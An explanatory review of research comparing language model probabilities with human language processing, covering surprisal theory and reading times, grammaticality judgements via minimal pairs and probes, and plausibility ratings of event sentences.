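# How language models and people differ in learning and processing language

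## What is being compared, and how is it measured?

A language model is a computer system that learns from text to assign a probability to each word that could come next. People also anticipate words, and they read expected words faster than unexpected ones. Psycholinguists, who study how people learn and process language, can therefore compare the two. Some want to use models to conveniently estimate how predictable a word is, without asking hundreds of volunteers. Others want to know whether a model could serve as a theory of human language, and opinions on this differ widely. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, cite one researcher who holds that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language, and several linguists who think the models are unsuitable as theories of cognition.

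The disagreement is partly about measurement. If one researcher asks a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical and another looks up the probability that the same system gives the sentence, they can get opposite results.

### From a sentence to a number

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokeniser cuts the text into word pieces (tokens) from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word may be several. In the GPT family of models, the space before a word is part of the word's first token. The model works from left to right, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token on the list, given everything that came before. To score a sentence, a researcher looks up the probability the model assigned to each token that actually comes next.

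Take "The dog chased squirrels", with invented probabilities that keep the sums easy:

| Word piece | Probability, given what precedes | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
| dog | 1/64 | 6 |
| chased | 1/32 | 5 |
| squirrel | 1/16 | 4 |
| s | 1/2 | 1 |

The sentence's string probability is the product of the five probabilities, here 1/1,048,576, or about one in a million. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability. With base 2, it is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A word that was certain has a surprisal of zero. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their surprisals, so "squirrels" has 4 + 1 = 5 bits and the whole sentence has 20.

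The one-in-a-million probability means very little by itself. Every further word multiplies the total by a number below one, so long sentences get low string probabilities however good they are. Researchers therefore mostly compare minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one small respect. Suppose the model gives "chase" 10 bits instead of the 5 it gave "chased", and everything else stays the same. Then "The dog chase squirrels" totals 25 bits, 5 more than the correct version, which makes it 32 times less probable.

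The 1/16 in the table is the combined probability of all words that begin with the piece "squirrel", including "squirrels". Assigning 1/16 to the singular and 1/32 to the plural therefore counts the plural twice. The probability of the singular is 1/16 multiplied by the probability that the next piece starts a new word. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that without such a correction, the probabilities of all possible words can add up to more than 1. In *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, Pimentel and Meister (2024) found this error in many recent linguistic studies, and correcting it changed measured results on sentence comprehension.

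### Grammatical, acceptable, plausible

In linguistic theory, a sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language. "Every child has studied" is grammatical, but "Every child have studied" is not.

Acceptability is how good speakers say a sentence sounds. "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" breaks no rule of English, so it is grammatical under the theory. But readers often struggle to work out that the rat did the eating, as Oh and Linzen (2025) point out in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, and a speaker may well call it a bad sentence.

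Plausibility concerns the world. "The archer released the interview" has nothing wrong with its grammar, but archers release arrows.

String probability mixes all of this together, along with the string's length and the frequency of its words. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) work out formally when a difference in probability is evidence about grammar. They note that human acceptability judgements also vary with how plausible the meaning is, as well as with how well formed the sentence is.

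### What researchers measure in people

The simplest measure is a rating, where people read a sentence and give it a number, say from 1 to 7. In a forced choice, they see two sentences and pick the better one. Pasternak (2026) reports in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* that experiments with people suggest forced choice is more powerful.

The cloze task measures prediction by asking people to supply the next word of an unfinished text. The share who produce a given word is its cloze probability. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) uses 216 sentence triplets from an earlier experiment. In one triplet, the target word "glasses" follows "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear", "She looks very different when she has to wear", or "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". Across all the triplets, people supplied the target about 91%, 20% and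 1% of the time in contexts like the first, second and third, respectively.

The cloze task measures low probabilities poorly. With 40 to 90 answers per gap, most words never turn up, so their estimated probability is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Nair and Oh avoid this by adding one to each count and a constant to the total. At their best-fitting setting, which adds 200, any word that none of 40 people produced gets a probability of 1/240, or about 8 bits of surprisal, whether it is unusual or absurd. A language model can assign different probabilities to unusual and absurd words, but Oh and Linzen estimate that a cloze experiment would need many millions of participants to distinguish them reliably.

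Reading times are recorded as people read, whereas ratings and cloze answers come after some reflection. In self-paced reading, each key press reveals the next word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera follows the reader's gaze. First-pass time runs from when the eyes enter a word from the left until they leave it in either direction. Go-past time starts at the same moment but runs until the eyes move past the word to the right, so it includes any rereading of earlier words. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) uses two standard datasets. The Natural Stories corpus has self-paced reading times from 181 people on 10 stories (10,256 words), and the Dundee corpus has eye movements from only 10 people but on more text, 20 newspaper articles (51,500 words).

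Finally, researchers ask comprehension questions, such as "Did the dog chase squirrels?" Often these only check attention, and researchers discard the reading times from trials with a wrong answer. But wrong answers can also be useful data, because they may show how the reader understood the sentence.

### Surprisal theory and the regression that tests it

*A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) proposed that the difficulty of each word in a sentence follows its surprisal, an idea known as surprisal theory. *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007) reached the same formula by treating difficulty as the work of updating one's beliefs about the structure of the sentence. Hale's paper won a Test of Time Award from the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026.

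In Levy's derivation, a reader at any point in a sentence has a probability for each structure the sentence might turn out to have, and the next word rules some of them out. If the remaining structures together had a quarter of the probability before the word, each becomes four times as probable. The relative entropy, a standard measure of how far the new beliefs are from the old ones, is then log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The word's own probability was also a quarter, so its surprisal is 2 bits too.

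It follows that a word's difficulty depends only on its probability, however that probability is computed. Hale used a small grammar with a number attached to each rule, but a neural network would do as well. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) objects to treating these sources as interchangeable. It compares the language models Pythia, GPT-2 and RoBERTa and finds that Pythia's probabilities correlate best with human cloze answers, though Pythia computes them differently from the other two. On Levy's account that difference would not matter if the probabilities agreed, but they do not, and the choice between them can change a study's conclusions. Nair and Oh describe one set of reading times that, when analyzed with cloze probabilities, suggested that readers speed up at predictable words rather than slow down at unpredictable ones. The result changed when other researchers used GPT-2's probabilities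 instead.

Long words and rare words slow readers down whatever their surprisal, and rare words also tend to have high surprisal. To test the theory, researchers therefore fit two regressions, statistical formulas that predict the reading time of each word. The baseline contains the word's length, position in the text and frequency. The second adds surprisal, often including that of the two preceding words, because a slowdown may only show up a word or two late. Researchers then check whether the second formula makes the observed reading times more probable (a higher log-likelihood). A formula with more terms always fits the data it was fitted to at least as well, so *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) splits the data into ten parts and, for each part in turn, fits both regressions on the other nine and scores them on that part. The size of the improvement is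 the language model's fit to reading times.

Studies in this literature report word frequency in two forms. The Zipf scale is logarithmic, with each point marking a tenfold increase in frequency. A word at 3 occurs about once per million words, and a word at 6 about once per thousand. Unigram surprisal, a word's surprisal when context is ignored, expresses the same information in bits. One Zipf point is about 3.3 bits.

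Surprisal usually passes the test. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) found that it improved predictions of reading times on all three of its Chinese reading corpora, for models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). An earlier study on a small Chinese dataset had found no improvement. Researchers also have to choose the unit of analysis. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) runs the comparison on characters as well as on larger units, and with characters the control for length drops out because every unit has length one. A positive result means that surprisal carries information about reading times beyond the controls, but not that readers compute probabilities the way the model does. Since about 2022, the fit has fallen as models have got better at predicting words.

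### Reading off a probability, or asking a question

A base model has only learned to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow instructions and answer questions. Some instruction-tuned models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before the answer. The extra training lets researchers ask the model for its judgement, but it does not bring the model closer to human readers. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) found that instruction-tuned models often predicted reading times worse than base models did.

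Hu and Levy illustrate the difference between the two methods with the words "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can feed the model these words and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The researcher can also put the words in a prompt that asks "What word is most likely to come next?" and compare the same two probabilities after the prompt. The second method tests grammar, but it also tests whether the model can interpret the question and report its own predictions. Across six models of the time, direct probabilities did as well as the questions or better, and the answers agreed less with the probabilities as the task moved further from next-word prediction. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a piece of grammar. Hu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that has never seen the word "grammatical", which could have learned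 every rule and still fail when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) finds that task demands hide ability mainly in small models. In October 2026, Pasternak reported tests of 17 instruction-tuned models, from 600 million to 35 billion parameters, on where emphasis belongs. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Comparing string probabilities identified the right sentence more often than chance in every model, and in the small models it was more accurate than both forced-choice and yes/no questions. In some of the larger models forced choice was more accurate, in a few cases by a wide margin. Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom produce capitals or bold type unprompted, so both sentences are improbable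 to begin with and the difference between them is less clear. Consistent with this, string probabilities lost proportionally more accuracy than forced choice when he replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols. Neither method is the true measure of a model's linguistic ability, so it is worth checking which one a study used before accepting its main claim.

### Which models researchers can measure

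To score a sentence, a researcher needs the model's probability for each word in it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can get these probabilities. Companies that sell access to closed models through a programming interface provide less. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, its interface returns log probabilities only for the words the model produces and up to 20 alternatives at each position. Researchers are often interested in an improbable word, which will not be among the 20. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove even these requests unless they switch reasoning off, which is not possible for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for log probabilities from Claude models through the OpenAI-compatible interface as "ignored". Google is somewhat more open, and Dong (2025), in *Unlock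 Gemini's reasoning*, announced that Gemini would return probabilities for the word piece it produces and the top alternatives. Researchers can also estimate a probability by sampling many answers and counting, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests, but a one-in-a-million continuation would take millions of samples.

This is a large part of why reading research still relies on small open models. Another reason is habit. Nair and Oh chose the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, because so many earlier studies had used it. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) uses Pythia, along with an open copy of GPT-2 and a family of 22 models with up to 2 billion parameters. Some of these come with saved copies from different stages of training, so researchers can track how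 a model's match with human readers changes as it learns. But what holds for GPT-2 or Pythia may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. Outside researchers can only ask GPT-6 Astra questions, so they cannot run the reading-time regression on it.

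## Do model probabilities match human judgements of grammaticality?

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky argued that "grammatical" cannot just mean "probable". English speakers recognise "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as a sentence, even though it is nonsense, but they don't recognise the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", as one. Both strings were very improbable in 1957. Chomsky also predicted that if someone ranked strings of the same length by how closely they approximate English statistically, grammatical and ungrammatical strings would be scattered throughout the list.

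The famous pair turned out to be a poor example. Sprouse et al. (2018) point out that the reversed string is about 38 times less probable than the original if one multiplies the probabilities of its trigrams (sequences of three words), a difference of about 5 bits in the right direction. The prediction about the whole list doesn't depend on this one example and has held up better.

Language models give every string some probability, including ungrammatical ones. This is useful because people write ungrammatical sentences and still expect a sensible response. But in some linguistic theories, an ideal grammar would give ungrammatical strings a probability of zero. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom Hu and colleagues quote, calls the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality "entirely foreign" to language models. Other researchers think models have learned the distinction, and that the right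 comparison of probabilities will reveal it.

### Minimal pairs

In 2016, Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg tested whether an earlier type of neural network could make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The keys to the cabinet", a network that uses only the nearest noun will wrongly give "is" a higher probability than "are". In 2018, Rebecca Marvin and Linzen extended the method to many more constructions by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

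The best-known collection of such items is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 sets of about a thousand English pairs each, generated from templates. Some sets test agreement, as in "These dogs like to jump" against "These dogs likes to jump". Others test binding, the rules for which noun a word like "himself" can refer to, or negative polarity items, words like "any" and "ever" that need a negation or something similar nearby. Others test island effects, which restrict what a question can ask about and make "Who do you wonder which picture of is on sale?" ungrammatical.

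Hu and colleagues report that GPT-2 (2019) and Llama-3-70B (2024) were about 80% accurate on BLiMP and two similar English collections, where guessing would give 50%. Nobody outside the companies that built the strongest closed models of 2026 can score them this way.

### Asking the model, or measuring it

In December 2023, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada published a much less favourable result in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. For each of 80 English sentences, they asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models tended to answer yes whether or not the sentence was grammatical, and they often changed their answer when asked again. People were more accurate and much more consistent. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models failed to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical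 ones.

*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024), a letter to the same journal, objected to the method. Hu and Levy had already found in 2023 that a model's answers to questions about language can be less accurate than its probabilities. The letter therefore paired each disputed sentence with a counterpart that used the same words except for the grammatical feature being tested, and compared the two probabilities. This was possible for two of OpenAI's older models, davinci2 and davinci3. Both nearly always preferred the grammatical version, but did poorly on centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another, as in the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog. People were also below chance on those sentences, with 47.1% correct.

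The letter also compared the size of the models' preferences with people's answers. The lower a sentence's surprisal relative to its counterpart, the more likely people were to accept it. The correlation was −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3, where −1 would be a perfect match. This is better evidence of a match with people than the models' accuracy, because it doesn't depend on a linguist's judgement of which sentences are correct.

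Some of those decisions were questionable. Dentella and colleagues marked "themselves" as an error when it referred to one person, and some participants accepted all of these sentences. They also marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted it. Hu and colleagues argue that such answers reflect real differences between speakers rather than lapses of attention.

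The original study had also let models answer freely, while people had to press one of two keys. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people by the original study's answer key, which the letter criticises. Davinci3's answers about whether a sentence was grammatical were still close to chance, even though it almost always gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

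Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied that the comparison was unfair because people had judged one sentence at a time, while the models were scored on choosing between two. They argued that if a model needs a second sentence for comparison, it already differs from people. They also argued that if probability did reveal grammaticality, there should be a threshold with grammatical sentences above it and ungrammatical ones below. The best threshold they found in the letter's data sorted only about 60% of the sentences correctly.

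### Messages and errors

Hu, Mahowald and Levy, three of the letter's five authors, then worked with Ethan Wilcox and Siyuan Song on a theory of what string probability contains. In this framework, a writer has a message in mind and either puts it into words correctly or makes an error. The probability of a string is the sum over all the ways it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

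Here s is the string and m is a message. The variable g is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if the writer makes an error. P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express the message. P(g | m) is the probability that they express it correctly (g = 1) or incorrectly (g = 0), and P(s | m, g) is the probability that they then produce s. To simplify the mathematics, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct string. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" therefore count as two messages, although they describe the same event.

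Their worked example combines "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of the eight possible strings are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". On Earth, people have more reason to talk about the moon than about several moons. To use invented numbers, suppose the message about the moon has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the message about several moons has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and a writer leaves off the verb's final "s" one time in a hundred.

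| String | Most likely origin | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | one moon, no error | 1 in 10,000 |
| The moon emerge | one moon, missing "s" on the verb | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The moons emerge | several moons, no error | 1 in 10,000,000 |

"The moon emerge" could also come from someone who meant several moons and left the "s" off "moons". With the same error rate, this adds only one in a billion to its probability. The ungrammatical string is ten times more probable than the grammatical "The moons emerge" because messages about one moon are much more common. GPT-2 also gives "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than "The moon emerge", but this doesn't show that it has failed to learn agreement. A fairer test compares "The moon emerge" with "The moon emerges", which express the same message. In the table, the correct version is 100 times more probable.

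Hu and colleagues call a pair of strings meaning-matched if the ungrammatical string is very likely to be a failed attempt at the grammatical string's message, so it isn't enough for the two to look alike. The pair is minimal if there is also only one error. They apply these definitions a little loosely, since they count "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" as a minimal pair. By their own definition, an ungrammatical string can have only one very likely message, and for "The moon emerge" that is probably "The moon emerges". Their other example is clearer. A model might assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" than to the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself", because sentences about "he" are far more common than sentences about anyone called Cordelia.

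The equation becomes much simpler for a properly matched pair. Errors are rare, so almost all of the grammatical string's probability comes from people who meant its message, m, and got it right. Its log probability is therefore roughly log P(m). The ungrammatical string's probability comes mostly from people who meant the same message and made one error, so its log probability is roughly log P(m) plus the log probability of making that error. Subtracting the first from the second leaves roughly the log probability of the error.

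This only works if the error rate is about the same for every message. Hu and colleagues note that it may be higher when the correct sentence would need several levels of centre embedding. The models in the PNAS letter did badly on this same construction, so those failures may be weaker evidence about grammar than failures on other constructions would be.

### Three predictions and 280,000 pairs

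Hu and colleagues derive three predictions from this framework and test them on about 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They use four base models: GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for the English pairs, and Chinese versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B for the Chinese pairs.

They first predict that the log probabilities of the two strings in a pair should be correlated. In the framework, an ungrammatical string with a common message should be more probable than one with a strange message, and the same should hold for their grammatical partners. If a model's probabilities depended only on grammar, every ungrammatical string would get about the same tiny probability. The correlation was strong and positive for every model and collection of pairs, including a set of deliberately implausible sentences. It weakened as the two sentences in a pair moved further apart in meaning, which the framework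 also predicts. The researchers measured this distance with a separate model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings.

This result rules out the idea that probability reflects grammar alone, but the test is easy to pass because the sentences in a pair share most of their words and are about the same length. Even a model based only on word frequencies, with no information about word order or grammar, would show a strong correlation.

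The second prediction is that the difference in people's acceptability ratings within a matched pair should correlate with the difference in log probability. If a sentence's acceptability depends on how plausible its message is and how many errors it contains, plausibility cancels out of both differences, and both measure the effect of the error. To test this, the researchers used existing ratings on a seven-point scale for English pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. People had rated each sentence by itself, so this comparison also addresses part of Leivada and colleagues' complaint.

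Before filtering, there were 1,883 English and 213 Chinese pairs. Many of the published pairs were not pairs in the framework's sense. One paired a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues removed the quarter of pairs whose strings differed most. Among the rest, pairs with a larger difference in log probability tended to have a larger difference in ratings, in both languages. In English, this relationship weakened as the sentences' meanings became less similar, as predicted, but the Chinese data showed no clear pattern. The researchers suggest that the Chinese pairs may vary too little in how closely they match, or the Chinese model for measuring meaning may be worse. A pattern would be hard to see anyway with about 200 pairs split into ten groups.

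### Is there a threshold?

The third prediction, which concerns the threshold that Leivada and colleagues looked for, is that probability may separate grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly if a researcher mixes them without regard to their messages. In the moon example, an error makes a string 100 times less probable, but the two messages differ in probability by a factor of 1,000. The range across everything people might say is far wider, so the difference between messages will often outweigh the effect of an error.

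There is also a more general reason why no threshold can work. The probabilities of all strings add up to one, so only a limited number of strings can be more probable than any given value. A language has no longest sentence, so it has infinitely many grammatical sentences, and nearly all of them fall below any threshold. Any ungrammatical string above the threshold is therefore more probable than infinitely many grammatical sentences.

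Hu and colleagues measured the separation on five English collections using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. None of the scores they tried had an AUC above 0.75, even with corrections for sentence length and word frequency. Chomsky was therefore about right to expect both kinds of string to be scattered through the list, even for a model with 70 billion parameters.

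The same models chose correctly in about 80% of matched pairs. This figure is directly comparable to the AUC, since both give the share of comparisons in which the grammatical sentence scores higher. Matching the sentences therefore improved the result only modestly for the best of the corrected scores. If differences between messages were all that obscured a model's knowledge of grammar, one might expect a larger gain. Some of the remaining errors may come from pairs that don't really match in meaning, and others from gaps in what the models have learned.

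Still, the threshold argument is not evidence against the models. A model with no grammar would fail the test, but so would a model with a perfect grammar if the messages varied enough, and we cannot tell from the failure which kind of model we have.

However, Leivada and colleagues are right that people can judge a single sentence. Chomsky's example works because readers can recognise the grammar despite the odd meaning, and string probability doesn't separate the two. Hu and colleagues answer that a test should suit whatever is being tested. That is a good defence of minimal pairs as a method, but it doesn't show whether a language model has anything like the human ability to judge one sentence at a time. It would be strange if models had no such ability, since they almost always write grammatical sentences. Hu and colleagues mention a mathematical result that would make its absence less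 puzzling. Under some conditions, a system can learn to produce sentences of a language even though it is impossible to learn exactly which language it is.

### Grammaticality inside the model

A model internally represents each word piece in a sentence as a long list of numbers, which it uses to calculate the probabilities for the next piece. These numbers may contain information about grammar that is hard to see in the probabilities. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on these numbers.

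Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, use a particularly simple probe. They take the numbers from the model's last layer at the end of each sentence, average them separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible representations. The probe classifies a new sentence by which way its representation lies along that direction, without needing a second sentence for comparison.

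One study tested probes on 25 language models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. It trained the probes on examples from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, then tested them on BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs. A probe succeeded on a set if it was at least five percentage points more accurate than probes trained with shuffled labels. Probes succeeded on 13.4% of the sets for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and on 94.0% for the best one, Qwen3-14B.

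Several further experiments checked what the probes were detecting:

- For 40 of the BLiMP sets, the researchers knew at which word the ungrammatical sentence goes wrong. Probes worked at that word and at the end of the sentence, but not at the word just before the error.
- Probes trained on one grammatical rule often worked on others. On average, 55.9% of the combinations succeeded.
- To rule out string probability, Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that had only learned to detect probability should then fail, but no model lost more than 3.2 percentage points of accuracy on average.
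- The researchers also tried the grammar probes on sentences that differed in other ways, such as plausibility or truth. Only 11.2% of these combinations succeeded.
- In the two Llama models they tested across languages, probes trained on English worked almost as well on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese as probes trained on those languages. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, the success rate fell sharply.

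*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also finds that probes separate BLiMP's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences better than string probability does. The probe scores are only moderately correlated with the probabilities, so the probes don't just recover string probability.

These results are good evidence that language models represent some difference between likely and grammatical sentences. Li and Kim go further and consider it settled that models can represent grammaticality. But even in the five models with the strongest results, the English probes counted as successful classified only about 67% of single sentences correctly. That is well above chance, but a person who got a third of such sentences wrong would not seem to know English very well. A more elaborate probe, or one that used a different layer of the model, would probably do better. When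 sentences were compared in pairs, the probes did worse than string probability in small models and sometimes better in large ones, with differences ranging from 13.4 points worse to 6.9 points better.

A probe also shows only that the model encodes the information. The researcher supplies the labels and finds the direction, and the model may not use that direction when it predicts the next word. Li and Kim leave to future work the questions of how a sentence ends up on one side or the other and whether this is related to the sentence's structure. They also point out that the training text may include papers about grammaticality, even the BLiMP paper. The model may therefore have learned from sentences that linguists marked as wrong, which children don't do when they learn English.

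### Making models choose

With closed models, researchers can only ask questions. In *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, Liu and Reiter (2026) showed five models two sentences at a time and asked which was more acceptable. This avoids the bias towards "yes", because the model has to pick one of the sentences. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so none of them is among the strongest of late 2026. The 1,184 pairs again came from *Linguistic Inquiry*, and 307 English speakers had already judged them for a study published in 2013. Each model answered every item 50 times.

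People chose the sentence that linguists preferred about 93% of the time, and most of the models did so more often than people. Liu and Reiter then grouped the pairs into BLiMP's categories and compared which categories were difficult for people and for models. The correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.92, depending on the model and the wording of the instructions, but only from 0.39 to 0.58 for individual pairs. The models' difficulties thus match people's fairly well by area of grammar, but less well by individual pair. Asking for a linguist's opinion rather than an ordinary participant's made little difference.

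I would trust the item figures more than the category ones.

There are few categories, and their sizes are very uneven. Binding has seven of the original examples, quantifiers three and subject-verb agreement one. The category correlations for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are identical under all three sets of instructions, which looks like a copying error.

Higher accuracy didn't make a model more like people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to 100% on many items, but its pattern of scores across the categories was the furthest from the human pattern. Llama 4 Maverick, which made more mistakes, was the closest. The model that agrees most often with linguists therefore isn't necessarily the best one for predicting what speakers will say.

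Binding was the hardest category for all five models, whereas people had most trouble with ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader has to fill in. One of the binding items on which models did worst pairs the correct sentence "Jack asked Sally to be allowed to take care of himself" with the same sentence ending in "herself". "Himself" is correct because Jack is asking for permission, so he would be the one taking care. Liu and Reiter suggest that the models choose "herself" because Sally is mentioned more recently than Jack.

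The framework of messages and errors offers another explanation. "Jack asked for Sally to be allowed to take care of herself" is grammatical, and the ungrammatical version only leaves out "for". A model that prefers the ungrammatical version may be responding to a sensible message with a small error, much as GPT-2 does with "The moon emerge".

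## Do model probabilities match human judgements of plausibility?

Researchers test plausibility by comparing two grammatical sentences that describe different events. One way to make such a pair is to swap the participants, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher." Both sentences contain the same words, so a model that ignored word order would give them the same score.

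Swapping the two nouns makes some sentences impossible and others merely unlikely. A laptop can't buy anything, so a sentence with a laptop as the buyer describes an impossible event. "The boy tutored the nanny" is unlikely but possible, since a nanny might need help with maths.

### Impossible and unlikely events

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested both kinds of swap. Of their 391 pairs, 128 have a person acting on a thing, and the swapped version is usually impossible. In another 129, both participants are animate and the swapped version is merely unlikely. The other 134 are controls describing events that are about equally plausible either way round, such as a cheerleader kissing a quarterback. The models correctly gave the two versions of these control pairs similar scores.

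People rated each sentence from 1 to 7 for how likely the event it described was to occur in the real world. After exclusions, there were 658 participants and about 23 ratings per sentence. The five models were GPT-2, GPT-J, MPT, BERT and RoBERTa, and the largest had 30 billion parameters. For GPT-2, GPT-J and MPT, a sentence's score was the probability the model assigned to it. BERT and RoBERTa fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so the researchers hid the words in turn and added up their log probabilities.

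They used two other collections. One has 395 pairs that change the object instead of swapping the roles, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The other has only 38 pairs, with role swaps like "The cop is arresting the criminal" and "The criminal is arresting the cop". The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the plausible sentence scored higher.

| | Laptop bought teacher (impossible) | Actor won battle (unlikely) | Criminal arresting cop (unlikely) | Boy tutored nanny (unlikely) |
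|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 |
| MPT | 97 | 93 | 89 | 84 |
| RoBERTa | 98 | 91 | 79 | 78 |
| BERT | 95 | 86 | 89 | 77 |
| GPT-J | 93 | 89 | 82 | 75 |
| GPT-2 | 95 | 88 | 84 | 74 |

The models nearly matched people on impossible events but did clearly worse on unlikely ones. The two extra collections help explain why. The models might have done well on the laptop sentences only because "buy" needs a living subject, but the subject of the actor sentences is alive in both versions, and the models still made more mistakes on them. People got every cop sentence right, so the unlikely pairs were not simply too hard.

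The human scores are slightly inflated. Kauf and colleagues kept only participants whose ratings separated the plausible sentences from the impossible ones by at least one point, so the 100% in the first column is partly a result of that selection. They also averaged over many raters, which removes individual mistakes. The impossible events are also a fairly easy test for models. A much simpler system that stores the typical participants of each verb got 90% of them right, though it was at chance on the nanny sentences.

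Some of the models' errors are understandable. The researchers counted "The orderly assisted the dentist" as the plausible version, but people rated the reverse as slightly more plausible. Other errors involve sentences with rare words such as "milliner". But most of the models also failed on "The craftsman taught the trainee" and "The principal scolded the child", where people had a clear preference.

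One possible reason for the gap is that people tend to write about unusual events. They rarely mention that a nanny tutored a boy, but they might write about a boy who tutored his nanny. Unlikely events may therefore be more common in text than in life, while impossible ones hardly appear at all. However, the study didn't count how often such events occur in the models' training text. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, so the gap may be smaller in today's models.

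### The same event in other words

Comparing two versions of a sentence doesn't show how much word choice affects the models' scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the unlikely events 0.38 lower than their plausible counterparts on average, and the impossible ones 0.78 lower. The models' scores, rescaled in the same way, fell by only 0.06 and 0.19. Much of the variation in the models' scores came from other factors, such as sentence length and word frequency.

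The effect of the words also shows in the correlation between the two versions of each pair. This correlation was slightly negative in people's ratings but between 0.57 and 0.95 in the models, because a rare word makes both versions improbable.

Models' scores are also less consistent than people's ratings when a sentence is reworded. People's ratings of paraphrases such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer" correlated at 0.90, while the models' scores correlated at between 0.27 and 0.56. The models' scores were much more consistent when only the grammar changed, as in "The laptop was bought by the teacher", with correlations from 0.79 to 0.93.

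A single sentence's probability is a poor guide to its plausibility, for much the same reason that it is a poor guide to grammaticality. The models' scores had an average correlation of only 0.17 with human ratings across all the sentences with two animate participants, which Kauf and colleagues used for the unlikely events, compared with 0.59 for the sentences about people and things.

### Does instruction tuning help?

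Training a model to give the sensible answers people prefer does not necessarily make its probabilities more sensible. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters. On the nanny sentences, Mistral's accuracy fell from 82% to 73% with instruction tuning. Falcon's fell from 79% to 74%, which was not a statistically significant change, and MPT's stayed at 71%. On the laptop and actor sentences, no model's accuracy changed by more than three percentage points.

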